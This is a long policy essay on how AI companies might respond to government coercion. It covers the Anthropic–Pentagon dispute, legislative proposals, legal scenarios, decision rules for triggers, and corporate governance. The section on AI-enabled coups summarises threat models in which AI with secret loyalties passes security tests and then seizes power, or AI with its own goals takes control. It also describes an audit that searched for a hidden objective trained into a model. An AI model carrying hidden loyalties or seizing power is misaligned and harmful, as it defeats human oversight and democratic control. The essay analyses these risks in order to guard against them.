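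In September the D.C. Circuit majority gave part of this argument legal force. It held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", because weighing the risks of a new technology was his responsibility. At the hearing in May, Judges Katsas and Rao had asked whether the court could legally second-guess his decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

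The ruling let the Pentagon exclude a supplier, but neither the ruling nor the three premises establishes that a company must supply it. At most, the premises show that a company shouldn't sell the military a tool and keep control of it, which a company could avoid by not selling. Even Thayer, whose institute backed the government in court, says that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business". A duty to supply needs the further premise that the country can't defend itself without this company, and that the company therefore owes its help much as a conscript does, though democracies pass laws to conscript people.

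### The reply

Michael's description of democratic government also weakens his own argument. If agencies carry out what Congress passes, an official's demand has authority only when a law supports it. No statute required AI companies to accept "any lawful use". The phrase came from a memorandum by Hegseth, an unelected official whom the Senate had confirmed. He added to what Congress had passed at least as much as Anthropic did.

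Suppliers also ordinarily choose what they sell and on what terms. Rozenshtein concludes that Anthropic can keep its red lines and the Pentagon can find another vendor: "Neither side gets to conscript the other." *The Trump Administration Is Trying To Make an Example* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, likewise defends a business's right to set terms for its own products. There are exceptions, such as railways, which have to carry everyone's freight, but those duties come from laws that bind the whole trade and that a company can read before entering it.

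Courts and Congress are also part of democratic government, so a company that sues is still acting within it. A judge, unlike a company, can also make officials produce their evidence. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the record "slim" when she examined the government's justification for its measures against Anthropic. In its rehearing petition, quoted by Bot Mutiny, Anthropic complains that the D.C. Circuit lets the Pentagon exclude a contractor without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive".

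The reply is weaker if the government has no other supplier. In 2026 the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI and xAI, so Anthropic's refusal left officials in control of defence policy. But if one developer had a system that no rival could match, it could decide whether the country had that capability by agreeing or refusing to supply it. Mowshowitz answers Smith that if a company is close to building something so powerful, nobody should build it yet. That may be right, but it doesn't settle who should control the system once it exists.

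### Rozenshtein's case for legislation

Rozenshtein thinks the argument over who was right misses a more serious problem, which is that a defence secretary and a chief executive were settling the rules for military AI in private, and either of their successors could change them. Another Lawfare article calls this "regulation by contract" and notes that, after a backlash, OpenAI used social media to announce changes to key terms of its Pentagon deal.

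Rozenshtein argues on practical grounds that a company's refusal can't constrain the government for long, because officials will buy an unrestricted model elsewhere. A statute would apply to every supplier and would outlast the president who signed it. Congress could specify which AI systems the military may buy and under what conditions. It could also say what companies must build into those systems or leave out, and require public reports on how the military uses them.

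To test his readers' consistency, he imagines xAI refusing to let an ordinary administration in 2029 use its model for asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. He thinks the president should be free to drop xAI. Anyone who defends Anthropic's right to refuse also has to defend xAI's, even if they dislike its reasons. The president's right to change suppliers wouldn't include a right to ruin xAI's other business, which is roughly the distinction Judge Lin drew.

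But Congress is slow. When Rozenshtein wrote in February, Congress had imposed some reporting duties but no substantive rules about which military uses were acceptable. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) discusses several newer proposals. Congress also can't foresee every choice involved in building and running an AI system.

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes a law intended to let companies refuse some government requests without overriding elected officials. Congress would ban certain kinds of AI from sensitive work, such as criminal investigations, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home. To use a particular system for such work, the president would submit its design, safeguards and test results to Congress, which would vote on an exception. Narrow AI systems and testing would be exempt.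 Officials who wilfully broke the ban would face penalties, as would companies that wilfully helped them. A developer that refused to supply an unapproved system would therefore be obeying the law.

O'Keefe concedes that a gridlocked Congress may judge technical safety poorly. He proposes a new research office for Congress, with separate staff for each party. Under his plan, a system that Congress couldn't agree on would stay banned, so gridlock would have a safer result, though it would keep some useful systems banned too. The original ban would need a president willing to sign it, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto.

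### When AI replaces the people who might refuse

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's elected president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers were slow to carry out their orders. Within three hours, 190 lawmakers had entered the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it partly credited the passive conduct of soldiers and police for that outcome.

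O'Keefe argues that AI could remove this check. Soldiers and civil servants have their own values, must obey the law and can go to prison for breaking it. An AI system built for perfect obedience would have no conscience or career to give it a reason to refuse an order, and one system might eventually do the work of a whole department.

Forethought develops the worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025). The report describes three ways in which a handful of people, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy:

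- A head of government could replace staff and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to him, so he would no longer need human support.
- The leaders of an AI project could build in a secret loyalty to themselves. Military robots might pass every security test and then carry out a coup once the army had deployed them.
- A few senior people could keep the best AI for themselves and use its skill at planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design to gain power until nobody could stop them.

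The argument for deferring to an elected government assumes that voters can remove officials. If an official could stay in power without anyone's cooperation, having won the last election would be a poor reason to obey him. But the report is not an argument for rule by developers either. The second route to a coup it describes is through the companies, and an executive with a veto over military AI might be the person planning one.

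Davidson and colleagues therefore propose safeguards that divide control. Developers would write and enforce rules against helping with a coup, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several independent groups. Governments would set principles for their own use of AI, oversee developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

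One objection from history is that human consent is a weaker check than it sounds. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana, argues that officers tend to back whichever side they expect to win. If so, a plotter may need only to look like the winner, and AI would change less than the theory implies, though what happened in Seoul suggests that the human check sometimes works.

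A more practical objection is that a model would find the rule against helping with coups hard to apply. Yoon cited his constitutional powers, and a model would have had a few hours to decide whether he was right. The rule would be useless if the model obeyed too readily, but a model that was too quick to refuse might fail a government facing a real attack. The D.C. Circuit's majority has also held that the Pentagon may treat trained-in refusals as a security risk, so a developer could lose its military business if it were the only one to adopt the rule. Congress could solve that problem by requiring every supplier to adopt it.

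Auditing depends on access to the model. In an Anthropic exercise published in 2025, four teams looked for a hidden objective that other researchers had trained into a model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, and the team without that access didn't. A secret programme that kept auditors away from the weights would probably make auditing worthless. Sharing capable systems more widely would help auditors but also give spies more places to steal them from.

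Buying AI from several suppliers divides control only if the suppliers can set different terms. In 2026 Hegseth required all of them to accept the same "any lawful use" clause. Still, having several suppliers would make it harder for any one company to plant a secret loyalty in AI systems throughout the armed forces.

A reader commenting on Forethought's summary of the report also warned that someone attempting an AI-enabled coup would have to trust AI systems to carry it out and couldn't easily use people to control them. AI systems with their own goals could therefore take power themselves. If so, even a would-be dictator has a selfish reason to want the safeguards.

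### A law passed by Congress, with court review

To compare the two arguments, suppose officials want a developer to adapt its model to search Americans' phone and bank records for signs of terrorism. In the first case, Congress has passed a law that creates the programme, specifies which companies must take part, and lets them challenge orders in court.

Once Congress has made the demand law, supporters of deference must conclude that the company should obey. Defenders of refusal lose most of their reply, because the law overrides a supplier's usual freedom to refuse, and courts and Congress have both had a say. Under Justice Jackson's opinion in the steel seizure case, a president's authority is greatest when he acts with Congress's approval. The company can still sue if it thinks the law is unconstitutional, and can lobby for repeal. Those who favour bargaining would have to do most of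 it before the vote.

People who think companies should defer to an elected government must also accept the limits that statutes place on officials. If a statute forbids warrantless searches, officials can't justify demanding them by calling the company undemocratic. If a statute makes participation voluntary, a company that stays out isn't defying the government.

The two sides still disagree about extreme cases, because elected governments can pass terrible laws. In 1942 President Roosevelt authorised the Army to remove people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, and Congress made disobedience a crime. The Supreme Court upheld a conviction under that law in 1944. About 120,000 people were detained, most of them American citizens, and Congress apologised in 1988. Few people would now blame a business for refusing to compile the lists. Approval by every branch of government therefore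 creates a strong duty to obey, but not an unlimited one.

### An emergency order from the president alone

If the president orders the same searches after a terrorist attack and Congress hasn't voted on them, obeying him has some democratic basis because he won an election, but every member of Congress won one too. Jackson thought a president's authority was uncertain when Congress had been silent.

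Congress's silence is also poor evidence that it agrees. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1983, Congress has been able to end a declared emergency only with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote of both houses. In 2019 it voted twice to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions.

Supporters of deference would have the company obey at first, since only the president can act within hours. But they must accept quick court review, because otherwise one elected official would decide alone. Defenders of refusal must concede that a company can't tell whether another attack is coming. Both sides should therefore accept the company giving the government temporary, reversible help. For example, it could run the searches on its own computers for two weeks while a judge considered the order. It would have much stronger grounds to resist handing over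 its weights before the ruling, because nobody could reliably undo the handover.

If the court took months to rule, or deferred to the president because the country was at war, supporters of deference would want the company to keep complying until it won. Defenders of refusal would want it to set a date for stopping, although that could mean committing a crime if the order proved valid.

### A secret order

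Secrecy undermines the deference argument's first premise, since voters can't punish a decision they never hear about. After the September 2001 attacks, President Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to collect some Americans' communications without the warrants normally required by law. Large telephone companies helped. According to a lawyer for its former chief executive, Qwest declined because officials offered no warrant or other legal authority. The press revealed the programme in 2005, and in 2008 Congress granted protection from lawsuits to the companies that had helped.

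A supporter of deference can answer that some operations have to be secret and that judges and elected members of Congress can check them on the public's behalf, but these officials can do so only if they have seen the order. The Bush administration briefed a few congressional leaders, who couldn't discuss what they heard with their colleagues or most of their staff. An order that only the president's subordinates have examined has very little democratic authority. O'Keefe's research office, which would have cleared staff and secure computers, is meant to make a proper check possible.

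Secrecy also complicates the case for refusal, because the public can't judge a refusal it doesn't know about. If a company discloses a classified operation because its executives disapprove of it, it makes the kind of unaccountable choice that critics accuse it of. A company that objects should try the legal routes first. FBI national security letters, for example, usually forbid recipients to disclose them, but a recipient may consult a lawyer and ask a judge to lift the ban.

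Both sides can therefore accept that the company should ask which law authorises the order and insist that a judge review it, in a closed court if necessary. If the judge approves the order, the company is in much the same position as it would be under an ordinary statute.

A company can also sometimes respond publicly without revealing the order. In early 2025 the British government reportedly gave Apple a secret order to provide access to encrypted backups. Apple said nothing about an order but stopped offering new British customers its strongest encryption for backups. It also brought a legal challenge, and that April a tribunal rejected the government's request to keep even the basic details of the case secret.

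### An order that a court has struck down

Finally, suppose a court rules the searches unlawful and officials tell the company to carry on. Supporters of deference would accept a refusal here, because the company agreed only to "all lawful uses", the Pentagon's own formula, and courts decide what is lawful. Defenders of refusal reach the same conclusion because the company would be helping officials break the law.

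The best precedent for a president defying the courts is Abraham Lincoln's. In 1861, at the start of the Civil War, he ignored Chief Justice Roger Taney's ruling that only Congress could suspend the right to challenge detention. But Lincoln explained himself to Congress, which authorised the suspension in 1863, so his example doesn't support a president whom both Congress and the courts oppose.

The company would also have a legal reason to stop. The Defense Production Act protects a business that obeyed an order a court later declared invalid. That protection would probably not cover work done after the ruling, and customers whose records the company had searched could sue.

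It can be hard to tell whether a court has struck an order down. An appeals court can suspend a trial judge's decision within days, and two courts can reach different results on related measures, as they did with Anthropic's two designations. Since the Supreme Court limited nationwide injunctions in 2025, a ruling won by one developer may not protect its rivals. The fairest rule is to follow whichever judgment is in force. A company that stopped complying after winning would therefore have to resume if an appeals court reinstated the order.

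The two sides agree most fully in this case, but it is also the most dangerous one for the company, because officials who ignore a judge may also punish anyone who obeys her. Federal marshals enforce court orders, but they work for the Justice Department, which answers to the president. The ruling would hold only if enough marshals, civil servants and company staff chose to follow it, so it would be much less secure once AI systems had taken over their work.

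## Which events should set the plan in motion

A company that knows how it would respond to coercion still has to decide when to put its plan into motion. It may have only hours if it waits for a written order, but its staff will soon stop taking the plan seriously if it reacts to every alarming speech. Naming its triggers in advance lets the company decide before anyone is frightened or has a deal to protect.

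### Where warnings come from

A good trigger comes early, rarely gives a false alarm and is directly visible to the company. No single event does well on all three criteria. The ratings below are judgements, because there are only a few cases to check them against.

| Kind | Event | Warning it gives | Chance that it misleads | Can the company see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal act | Defense Production Act order | Hours to weeks | Low about the demand, high about a national programme | Yes, if it receives the order |
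| Legal act | Secrecy order | Almost none | Low | Perhaps only one or two people |
| Legal act | Bar on foreign staff | Hours | Moderate | Yes |
| Political sign | Bill in Congress | Months or years | Very high | Yes |
| Political sign | Budget line | Months | Moderate | Only if it is unclassified |
| Political sign | Officials' statements | Months, or none | Very high | Yes |
| Technical event | Model with clear military value | Days to months | High | Yes, often before officials do |
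| Event abroad | War | Weeks to months | High | Yes |
| Event abroad | Rival's breakthrough | Months | High | Only if the rival reveals it |

Legal acts are the most reliable triggers, but they come so late that the company can use only what it has already prepared. They are also weaker evidence of a national programme than they seem. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, describes how presidents of both parties have stretched the idea of national defence to turn a wartime law into a general economic tool, so an order for extra computing capacity may just be routine purchasing. The plan should therefore depend on what officials demand, whatever law they cite. A demand for model weights or retraining would require involving the board and filing in court, while a request for faster delivery might need only a lawyer's advice.

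A developer can easily miss an order sent to another company. The government didn't publish its June 2026 directive against Anthropic, and the tracking service Digital Policy Alert cites Anthropic's own statement for what it required. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Egan, 2026) discusses the directive. If it had also barred Anthropic from talking about it, rivals would have seen two models disappear without knowing why. Even within the company that receives an order, the lawyer who reads it may not be allowed to tell her colleagues what it says, so the plan has to let her start it without giving a reason.

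Political signs come much earlier, but a takeover usually doesn't follow. The R Street Institute observes that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for sweeping political control, so such calls are weak evidence that a takeover is coming. A congressional commission made an AGI programme its top recommendation in 2024, and two years later the United States still has none. Only about one bill in fifty has become law in recent Congresses. A bill may also point to a different kind of intervention. After OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, a House member proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). That would be a reason to prepare for a shutdown order, but it gives little reason to expect being made to work for the state.

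Political signs can also contradict one another within months. In June, Lichtenberg reported, Trump said that making the public partners in AI companies would be "a beautiful thing". In late September he and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A developer that went on alert in June would have had good reason to relax by October.

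The government's treatment of neighbouring industries is probably a better guide than official statements about AI. By April 2026 the president had told defence contractors to stop buying back their shares and to limit their chief executives' pay, according to Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026). The government had also become the largest shareholder in both Intel and the miner MP Materials. These measures are more informative than a speech because they took money or political effort. A budget line for a national AI programme would be informative for the same reason, but the lack of one in the public budget is weak evidence that no programme exists, because Congress funded the Manhattan Project without most of its members knowing what it was.

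A developer often learns of a technical event before the government does, because it runs the tests. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold that could also serve as a trigger for this kind of plan, because any defence ministry would want a model that met it. The threshold, which Anthropic wrote with its own safeguards in mind, covers AI that could replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers in fields where fast progress might upset the global balance of power, such as weapons, energy and AI itself. The working test is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

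A technical event can lead to legal action within days. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on a Tuesday, and the export-control directive arrived that Friday (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Any technical measure that took more than three days to build would have had to be started before the release to be ready in time. For such measures, a better trigger is the company's own test result or its decision to release the model.

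War can quickly make a government willing to use compulsion. Congress passed the Defense Production Act about eleven weeks after North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. But most foreign shocks don't lead to compulsion. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, and the US government responded mainly by tightening controls on chips. The war with Iran doesn't appear to have led to any order compelling an AI company to work either. If a foreign rival kept its breakthrough secret, an American developer might hear of it only from officials who were also asking the developer for something.

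### How sure the company should be

Some steps are cheap enough to take on a faint suspicion, while others would be reckless without strong evidence. Decision theory offers a simple rule for telling them apart. Let *p* be the probability that a coercive demand arrives within some period, such as the next six months. Let *a* be the cost of acting if no demand comes, and *b* the harm from failing to act if one does. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*a*, and waiting has an expected cost of *pb*. The company should act when *pb* is larger than (1 − *p*)*a*, which rearranges to:

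*p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*)

Suppose that retaining lawyers who know the relevant statutes costs 1 if the company never needs them, and that facing a demand without them would cost 50. The company should then retain them if it puts the chance of a demand above 1/51, or about 2 per cent. Suspending a service might cost 40 if no demand comes, because customers would leave, and failing to suspend it might cost 60 if one does. The company should then suspend the service only if it puts the chance of a demand above 40 per cent.

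Suppose a company estimates a 5 per cent chance of a government demand, and then officials ask for a list of its foreign employees. The company believes officials would make this request in 60 per cent of cases where a demand follows and in 10 per cent of cases where none does. Out of 1,000 cases, 50 would bring a demand, and officials would have made the request in 30 of those. They would also have made it in 95 of the other 950. A demand would therefore follow 30 of the 125 requests, which raises the company's estimate to 24 per cent.

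That justifies retaining the lawyers but not suspending the service. The company should already have retained the lawyers, since its starting estimate of 5 per cent was above the 2 per cent threshold. The warning changes the decision only for steps with thresholds between 5 and 24 per cent. One such step might be building a system to restrict a model to verified users. If building it unnecessarily would mean a loss of 10 and lacking it in a crisis would mean a loss of 90, the company should start once its estimate reaches 10 per cent.

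A second warning of the same quality would raise the estimate from 24 to about 65 per cent, enough to justify suspension. But the estimate rises that much only if the two warnings are independent, and a bill and a speech in the same week are often reactions to the same event. Before doing anything expensive, a company would be wise to look for warnings with different causes, such as a new clause in government contracts and a striking test result.

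All these inputs are guesses, but the starting estimate deserves the most debate because changing it is more likely to change the company's decisions. If false alarms were twice as common, the estimate after one warning would be 14 per cent instead of 24, and the company would make the same two decisions. But if the company had started at 10 per cent instead of 5, the same warning would have raised its estimate to exactly 40 per cent, the threshold for suspending the service.

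Companies may also exaggerate *b*, which should include only harm that acting would prevent. If officials already had a copy of the weights, suspending the service would prevent very little harm. With *b* at 10, the threshold would rise to 80 per cent.

Finally, the rule leaves out the option of acting later. A company can wait for better evidence before a step that takes an afternoon, but security clearances took Anthropic 18 months, so a company has to estimate a year and a half in advance how likely it is to need them.

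### OpenAI's promise to assist another project

At least one developer has published a condition under which it would help another project. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The details would be agreed case by case, but OpenAI gave a "better-than-even chance of success" within two years as a typical trigger.

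The condition in OpenAI's Charter is too vague to act on without much argument. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but it doesn't define a value-aligned project, explain what assistance would involve, or specify who would estimate the odds of success. A national programme might qualify, and its director would surely call it safety-conscious. But a programme built on OpenAI's own models would hardly be a competitor that was ahead of OpenAI, so the promise might not apply.

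Even odds are also a strange threshold. Under the rule above, 50 per cent is right only if *a* and *b* are equal, meaning that helping a project that was going to fail would be as bad as racing one that was about to succeed. OpenAI made the promise because it feared a late race with no time for safety precautions. If that race would be as dangerous as OpenAI feared, the company should stop competing at much lower odds.

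It is unclear whether the promise still stands. In April 2026 OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new statement of what guides its work. Euronews (2026) noticed that it didn't mention stepping aside. The statement says only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Altman also promised to be open about when and why the company's principles change, but didn't mention the old clause. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, with the clause intact.

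OpenAI seems to have kept its Charter's promise to stop competing with another project and help it, without basing its plans on that promise. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November, proposes shared safety standards and credits commercial competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power. That is hard to reconcile with a plan to stop competing, so the head of a national programme shouldn't count on the Charter to secure OpenAI's help.

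### Fixed commitments or discretion

Anthropic once had a firmer trigger, which Semafor called "binary". Under its first scaling policy, from September 2023, it would pause if a model reached a set level of dangerous ability before the matching safeguards were ready. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment that it would pause regardless of what its competitors did. Hegseth delivered his ultimatum to Amodei on the same day. There is no evidence that the two were connected, and Anthropic had dated one of the goals that accompanied the new policy 19 February, five days earlier.

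Anthropic (2026) explained the change by saying that the preset levels were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the highest security standards alone. It feared that if careful companies paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

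The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because admitting it could mean expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund discuss this problem in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* and point out that the promise was never as firm as it looked, since a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent ones. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they would rather it be honest about its constraints than make a promise it wouldn't keep. Still, they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit pledge would have drawn far more scrutiny.

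Other critics were harsher. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. This distrust could also weaken a company's plan for being coerced by the government, because officials who have watched a company abandon one published trigger may not take the next one seriously.

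Anthropic kept some triggers for delay, but they now depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its frontier competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. These triggers are weak because, as Anthropic admits, it often won't know enough to tell whether either situation applies. They may not last long either, as Anthropic (2026) lists four further versions of the policy by July.

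Anthropic has slowed down even when the decision was left to its own discretion. On 30 November it announced a six-week delay to its next model, and Amodei said he could extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety and security by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Investors don't seem to have been worried, since the company's shares rose (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

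But outsiders can't easily check a discretionary pause. News reports even differed on what Anthropic had delayed. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) described a pause in general release, while ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described a delay in training. It's also unclear what progress would satisfy Amodei in January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same day, Amodei (2026) wrote that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but he didn't say there what would convince the company of that.

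A public goal with a date is a useful compromise. In February Anthropic set out to build an in-house method of finding jailbreaks in its filters against chemical and biological weapons. By 1 January 2027, the method had to match the combined efforts of everyone in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished on 6 October. The goal wasn't binding and Anthropic judged the result itself, but the goal was specific enough for outsiders to ask what the comparison had shown.

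Cheap steps should be fixed commitments. Retaining lawyers, for example, doesn't put a company behind its rivals, so Anthropic's worry about pausing alone doesn't apply. Expensive steps share the old pause's other weakness, because executives who would lose revenue by suspending a service will find reasons to think the threshold hasn't been reached. The company can make this harder by tying such steps to an event that is difficult to dispute, such as a written demand for its model weights. It could also commit to deciding promptly without fixing the response in advance. Named people would have to meet within 24 hours of the demand, choose a response and record their reasons. If they couldn't agree, a default response would take effect.

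### Whether to publish the triggers

Officials may decide not to make a demand if they know in advance what they would lose by making it. Suppose they would gain 20 from coercing a developer but lose 50 if it responded by suspending its service. If they think there is a 30 per cent chance of suspension, their expected loss is 15, which is less than the gain, so they go ahead. A credible published plan might raise their estimate to 60 per cent. Their expected loss would then be 30, and they would hold back.

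However, publishing the plan also gives officials time to prepare. If they used that time to arrange another supplier, halving the harm from a suspension, their expected loss would be 15 again and they would go ahead. Publication is therefore most likely to deter officials when they can't easily replace the company. But that is also when they have the strongest motive to secure the model before the company can withdraw it.

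Some evidence suggests that a company's attitude can provoke officials. A senior official blamed the June export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling concerns about Fable 5, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), but this is one side's account of a disputed conversation. In the Pentagon dispute, the two courts disagreed about whether officials had been punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. In both episodes, officials were reacting to a company they believed was resisting them at the time, so neither shows how they would respond to a plan published calmly a year before any demand.

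A published line also shows officials how far they can go without crossing it. If a developer announced that it would go to court over any demand for its weights, officials could instead ask for early access to its models, then for an official stationed in the laboratory, and then for the developer to run a copy on government machines "for testing". Each request might seem too small to fight. The company could guard against this by reviewing its total concessions every few months, even if no single request had set off the plan.

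Technical triggers are also risky to publish, because a developer that announced that a model had reached the threshold for military value would be telling foreign intelligence services which weights to steal.

The safest triggers to publish are those that officials have no reason to pre-empt. Without endangering any military operation, a developer can announce that it would go to court to challenge a demand for its model weights, and that it would give notice before withdrawing from government work. Rivals could then adopt similar policies independently, which competition law allows. The company would do better to keep private its probability estimates, technical thresholds and any plan to suspend a service, and to let a few outside reviewers, bound to secrecy, check them.

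However, a secret plan to suspend a service can't deter anyone. The company could describe it privately to a few senior officials before any dispute, but they might then start looking for another supplier.

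## Who decides inside the company

In a US corporation, the board of directors has the legal authority to choose a response when a trigger starts the plan. The board appoints the chief executive and usually lets them sign contracts, start lawsuits and withdraw products without asking each time. The chief executive could therefore accept, negotiate or decline most government requests alone, unless the board had reserved the decision for itself.

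Shareholders elect directors, can sometimes sue them, and vote on mergers and on the sale of nearly all the company's assets, but they can't give the board orders. A developer could join a national programme by contract without asking its shareholders, but would need their vote to merge into one.

Staff normally have no formal say, but they can overturn a decision by threatening to leave. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, writes that Sam Altman returned to OpenAI in 2023, four days after the board dismissed him, after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but the company could hardly have kept operating if those employees had left. Most of the directors who had removed Altman left after his return.

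### What directors owe the company

Alphabet (Google's parent), Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are all Delaware corporations. Delaware law requires directors to inform themselves before deciding and to act loyally and in good faith. If they do, judges normally won't second-guess the decision, even if it loses a lot of money.

Directors of an ordinary company have to aim at the shareholders' long-term financial benefit. In 2010 a Delaware judge enforced this duty against the two men who controlled the classified-ads site craigslist. They had adopted a defence against eBay, a minority shareholder, to protect the site's public-spirited culture, and the judge ruled that directors of a for-profit corporation can't openly choose not to maximise its value. The board of an ordinary AI developer can still turn down a profitable government contract, but it should record a business reason,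 such as retaining staff or keeping foreign customers' trust.

Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom than directors of an ordinary corporation. They must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. They meet this duty if their decision is informed, they have no personal stake in it, and a person of sound judgment could approve it. The board could therefore openly accept a heavy loss for a principle connected to the company's purpose. Courts have hardly tested the rule, so it is uncertain how heavy that loss could be, but the duty to balance means the board can't ignore the shareholders altogether.

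Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, and in a listed company they must hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. An investor who wanted Anthropic to be more obliging to the Pentagon would need about 24,100 shares, at the offering price, to sue. A person whom the Pentagon had used Claude to watch could not sue under this rule. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's benefit status might lead some investors to value its shares less, particularly if that status became an issue again, as it arguably had in the Pentagon dispute.

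Neither kind of company may knowingly break the law. In 2011, a judge wrote in a case about a coal company's safety violations that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". Directors can decline an offer, challenge an order they honestly believe is invalid, or leave a line of business, but they can't vote to defy a valid order, even if the fine is small or the cause is good.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

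Anthropic gives a trust and its founders separate powers over the board. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before its public offering, describes two special kinds of share that carry votes but no claim on profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds one kind, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the other, Class F, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters and on the remaining directors. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) kept these terms, and Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the offering had closed.

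The founders' share was meant to help insulate them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the company's warning that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. Amazon and Google mainly hold non-voting shares.

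The founders' control has two weak points. If a majority of them can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share also disappears if five of the seven founders leave the founders' company, so that it has fewer than three for 90 days. If the share disappears, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the trust to run Anthropic. Until then, on his reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders get a separate class of share for limited votes of this kind.

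The trust would have little part in a crisis lasting hours, because the company's filing denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They can advise, and can replace directors who decided badly. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good-governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its four current members are Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Officials can't dismiss the trustees but could pressure the institutions some of them work for. In 2025 the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion of Harvard's research funding, a freeze that a judge later ruled unlawful.

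A vacant board seat can affect who controls a company more than its share classes do. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the board had seven seats before the listing. The trust could fill four of them, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties. One of the trust's seats had been vacant since May, which left six directors. Amodei would therefore have needed only two others to win a vote, and one of the six was his sister. The trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat.

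### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove every director of OpenAI's operating company, which is also a public benefit corporation. The Foundation owned only about 26 per cent of the company when this structure took effect in October 2025. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, directors deciding safety and security questions must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits.

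That gives OpenAI's board a clearer right than Anthropic's to accept losses when a demand would make a model unsafe. The right may not help with a demand to use a safe model for something objectionable, such as mass surveillance, because a court might not count that as a safety question. It also depends on an agreement that the parties can change. A critic told Fortune (2026) that if the structure got in the way of a stock market listing, he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify the agreement. The boards of the Foundation and the company began with nearly the same members, so the Foundation would have been unlikely to overrule the company's board.

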